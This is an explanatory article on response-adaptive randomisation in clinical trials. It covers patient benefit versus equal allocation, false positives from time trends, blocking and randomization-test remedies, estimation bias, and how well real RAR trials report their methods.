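The biased-coin trial has nine fewer failures than the equal-allocation trial, mostly because it enrolls fewer patients. With the same 210 patients, equal allocation would produce about 152 failures, so assigning more patients to the better treatment prevents only about two. Patients left out of the smaller trial would still be treated elsewhere, and some of those treatments would fail.

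The smaller sample size is also hard to explain. By the usual variance formula, assigning 43 percent of patients to the control should save about one patient, but the reported saving is nine. Some of the gain may come from how the test behaves after adaptive allocation, but Zhu and colleagues report no false-positive rates, and the accompanying commentary faults Korn and Freidlin for the same omission. The reply by Zhu and colleagues shows that adaptive allocation need not reduce power, but it is weaker evidence of a worthwhile benefit to patients.

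The commentary lists other assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's result, including that doctors observe the outcome quickly and that the trial does not stop early. Allowing early stopping could make RAR look better, but a slower outcome could only make it look worse. Assuming a quick outcome therefore favors RAR, even though Korn and Freidlin reject it.

Response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) is more useful with several treatments than with two, because a trial can move patients away from poor treatments while maintaining the size of the control group. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide from October 2025, suggests fixed or fairly restricted allocation for two treatments. For several treatments with a common control, it suggests that giving the control a higher fixed share of patients and using RAR among the other treatments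 may work best.

### Time trends and bias

Proschan and Evans (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, list time trends as the first problem. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, but care improves during the trial, so that 40 percent of the first 100 patients recover and 60 percent of the next 100. The first 100 are split evenly between the treatments. A looks better by luck, so the trial assigns it to 80 of the next 100. Overall, 68 of A's 130 patients recover (52 percent), compared with 32 of B's 70 (46 percent). The difference comes entirely from A having more of the later patients.

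Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, measured how often such trends produce false positives. Robertson and colleagues report that Villar's example had 100 patients in groups of ten and a test meant to have a 5 percent error rate. When the control's success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, a design that strongly favors the leading treatment had an error rate of almost 25 percent. The error rate for Thall and Wathen's method rose from 9 percent without a trend to almost 15 percent, while the rate for the square-root target stayed just above 5 percent throughout. Villar and colleagues conclude that a trend is a serious concern only when it is large, with a change of more than 25 points.

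One remedy is to keep the assignment probabilities fixed within blocks of patients and compare the treatments inside each block. Chandereng (2019) develops this approach in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*. In the example above, A and B have equal recovery rates in each half, so the false difference disappears. Blocks also work well when outcomes arrive late, as batches do for a bandit learner, but Korn and Freidlin showed that blocking can increase the number of patients needed.

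Another remedy is a randomization test, which *Using Randomization Tests to Preserve Type I Error With Response-Adaptive and Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (Simon and Simon, 2011) develops for adaptive trials. The analyst keeps the observed outcomes in order, reruns the allocation rule thousands of times as if the treatments were identical, and checks how often the resulting difference between treatments is at least as large as the observed one. This keeps the false-positive rate correct under a trend, but can reduce power considerably.

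Delayed outcomes make the choice harder. A trial can lower r by recruiting more slowly, but a longer trial leaves more time for care and the patient population to change.

Critics also object that adaptive allocation biases the estimates. If a treatment has bad luck early, it gets fewer patients, so later results don't correct the poor start. Without early stopping, the bias in a treatment's estimated success rate is

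−(covariance of its estimated rate and its number of patients) / its expected number of patients

The estimate for each treatment is too low, on average, when good results attract more patients to it. The bias in the difference between two treatments can be positive or negative. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* found that Bayesian adaptive allocation greatly overestimated the difference in simulated 200-patient trials, and more so when patients' prognosis drifted. Robertson and colleagues reply that the trials in this line of work also allowed early stopping, which caused most of the bias. Without early stopping, the bias tends to be small for the urn and for some Bayesian designs, and weighting by the allocation probabilities can remove it. Delay also reduces the bias, because the allocation depends on fewer outcomes, and with a one-year outcome in the 200-patient trial the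 bias is zero.

### What trials have reported

Wilson and colleagues found that trials with results had used an average of 22 percent fewer patients than their planned maximum, and that none had assigned too many patients to ineffective treatments. Because 85 percent of the trials also planned other adaptations, such as early stopping, the 22 percent figure does not measure how much response-adaptive randomization contributed.

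There is little evidence on how real trials dealt with delay. Wilson and colleagues found that 71 percent of the trials gave no clear details of their statistical implementation, and that over half of those with results did not adequately report how the allocation changed. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in an editorial also called *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, call for better reporting and for integrating RAR with the international E20 guideline on adaptive trials, which regulators issued as a draft in 2025. They also cite a review of 39 RAR trials, some of which supplied pivotal evidence for drug approvals, including the approval of lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease.
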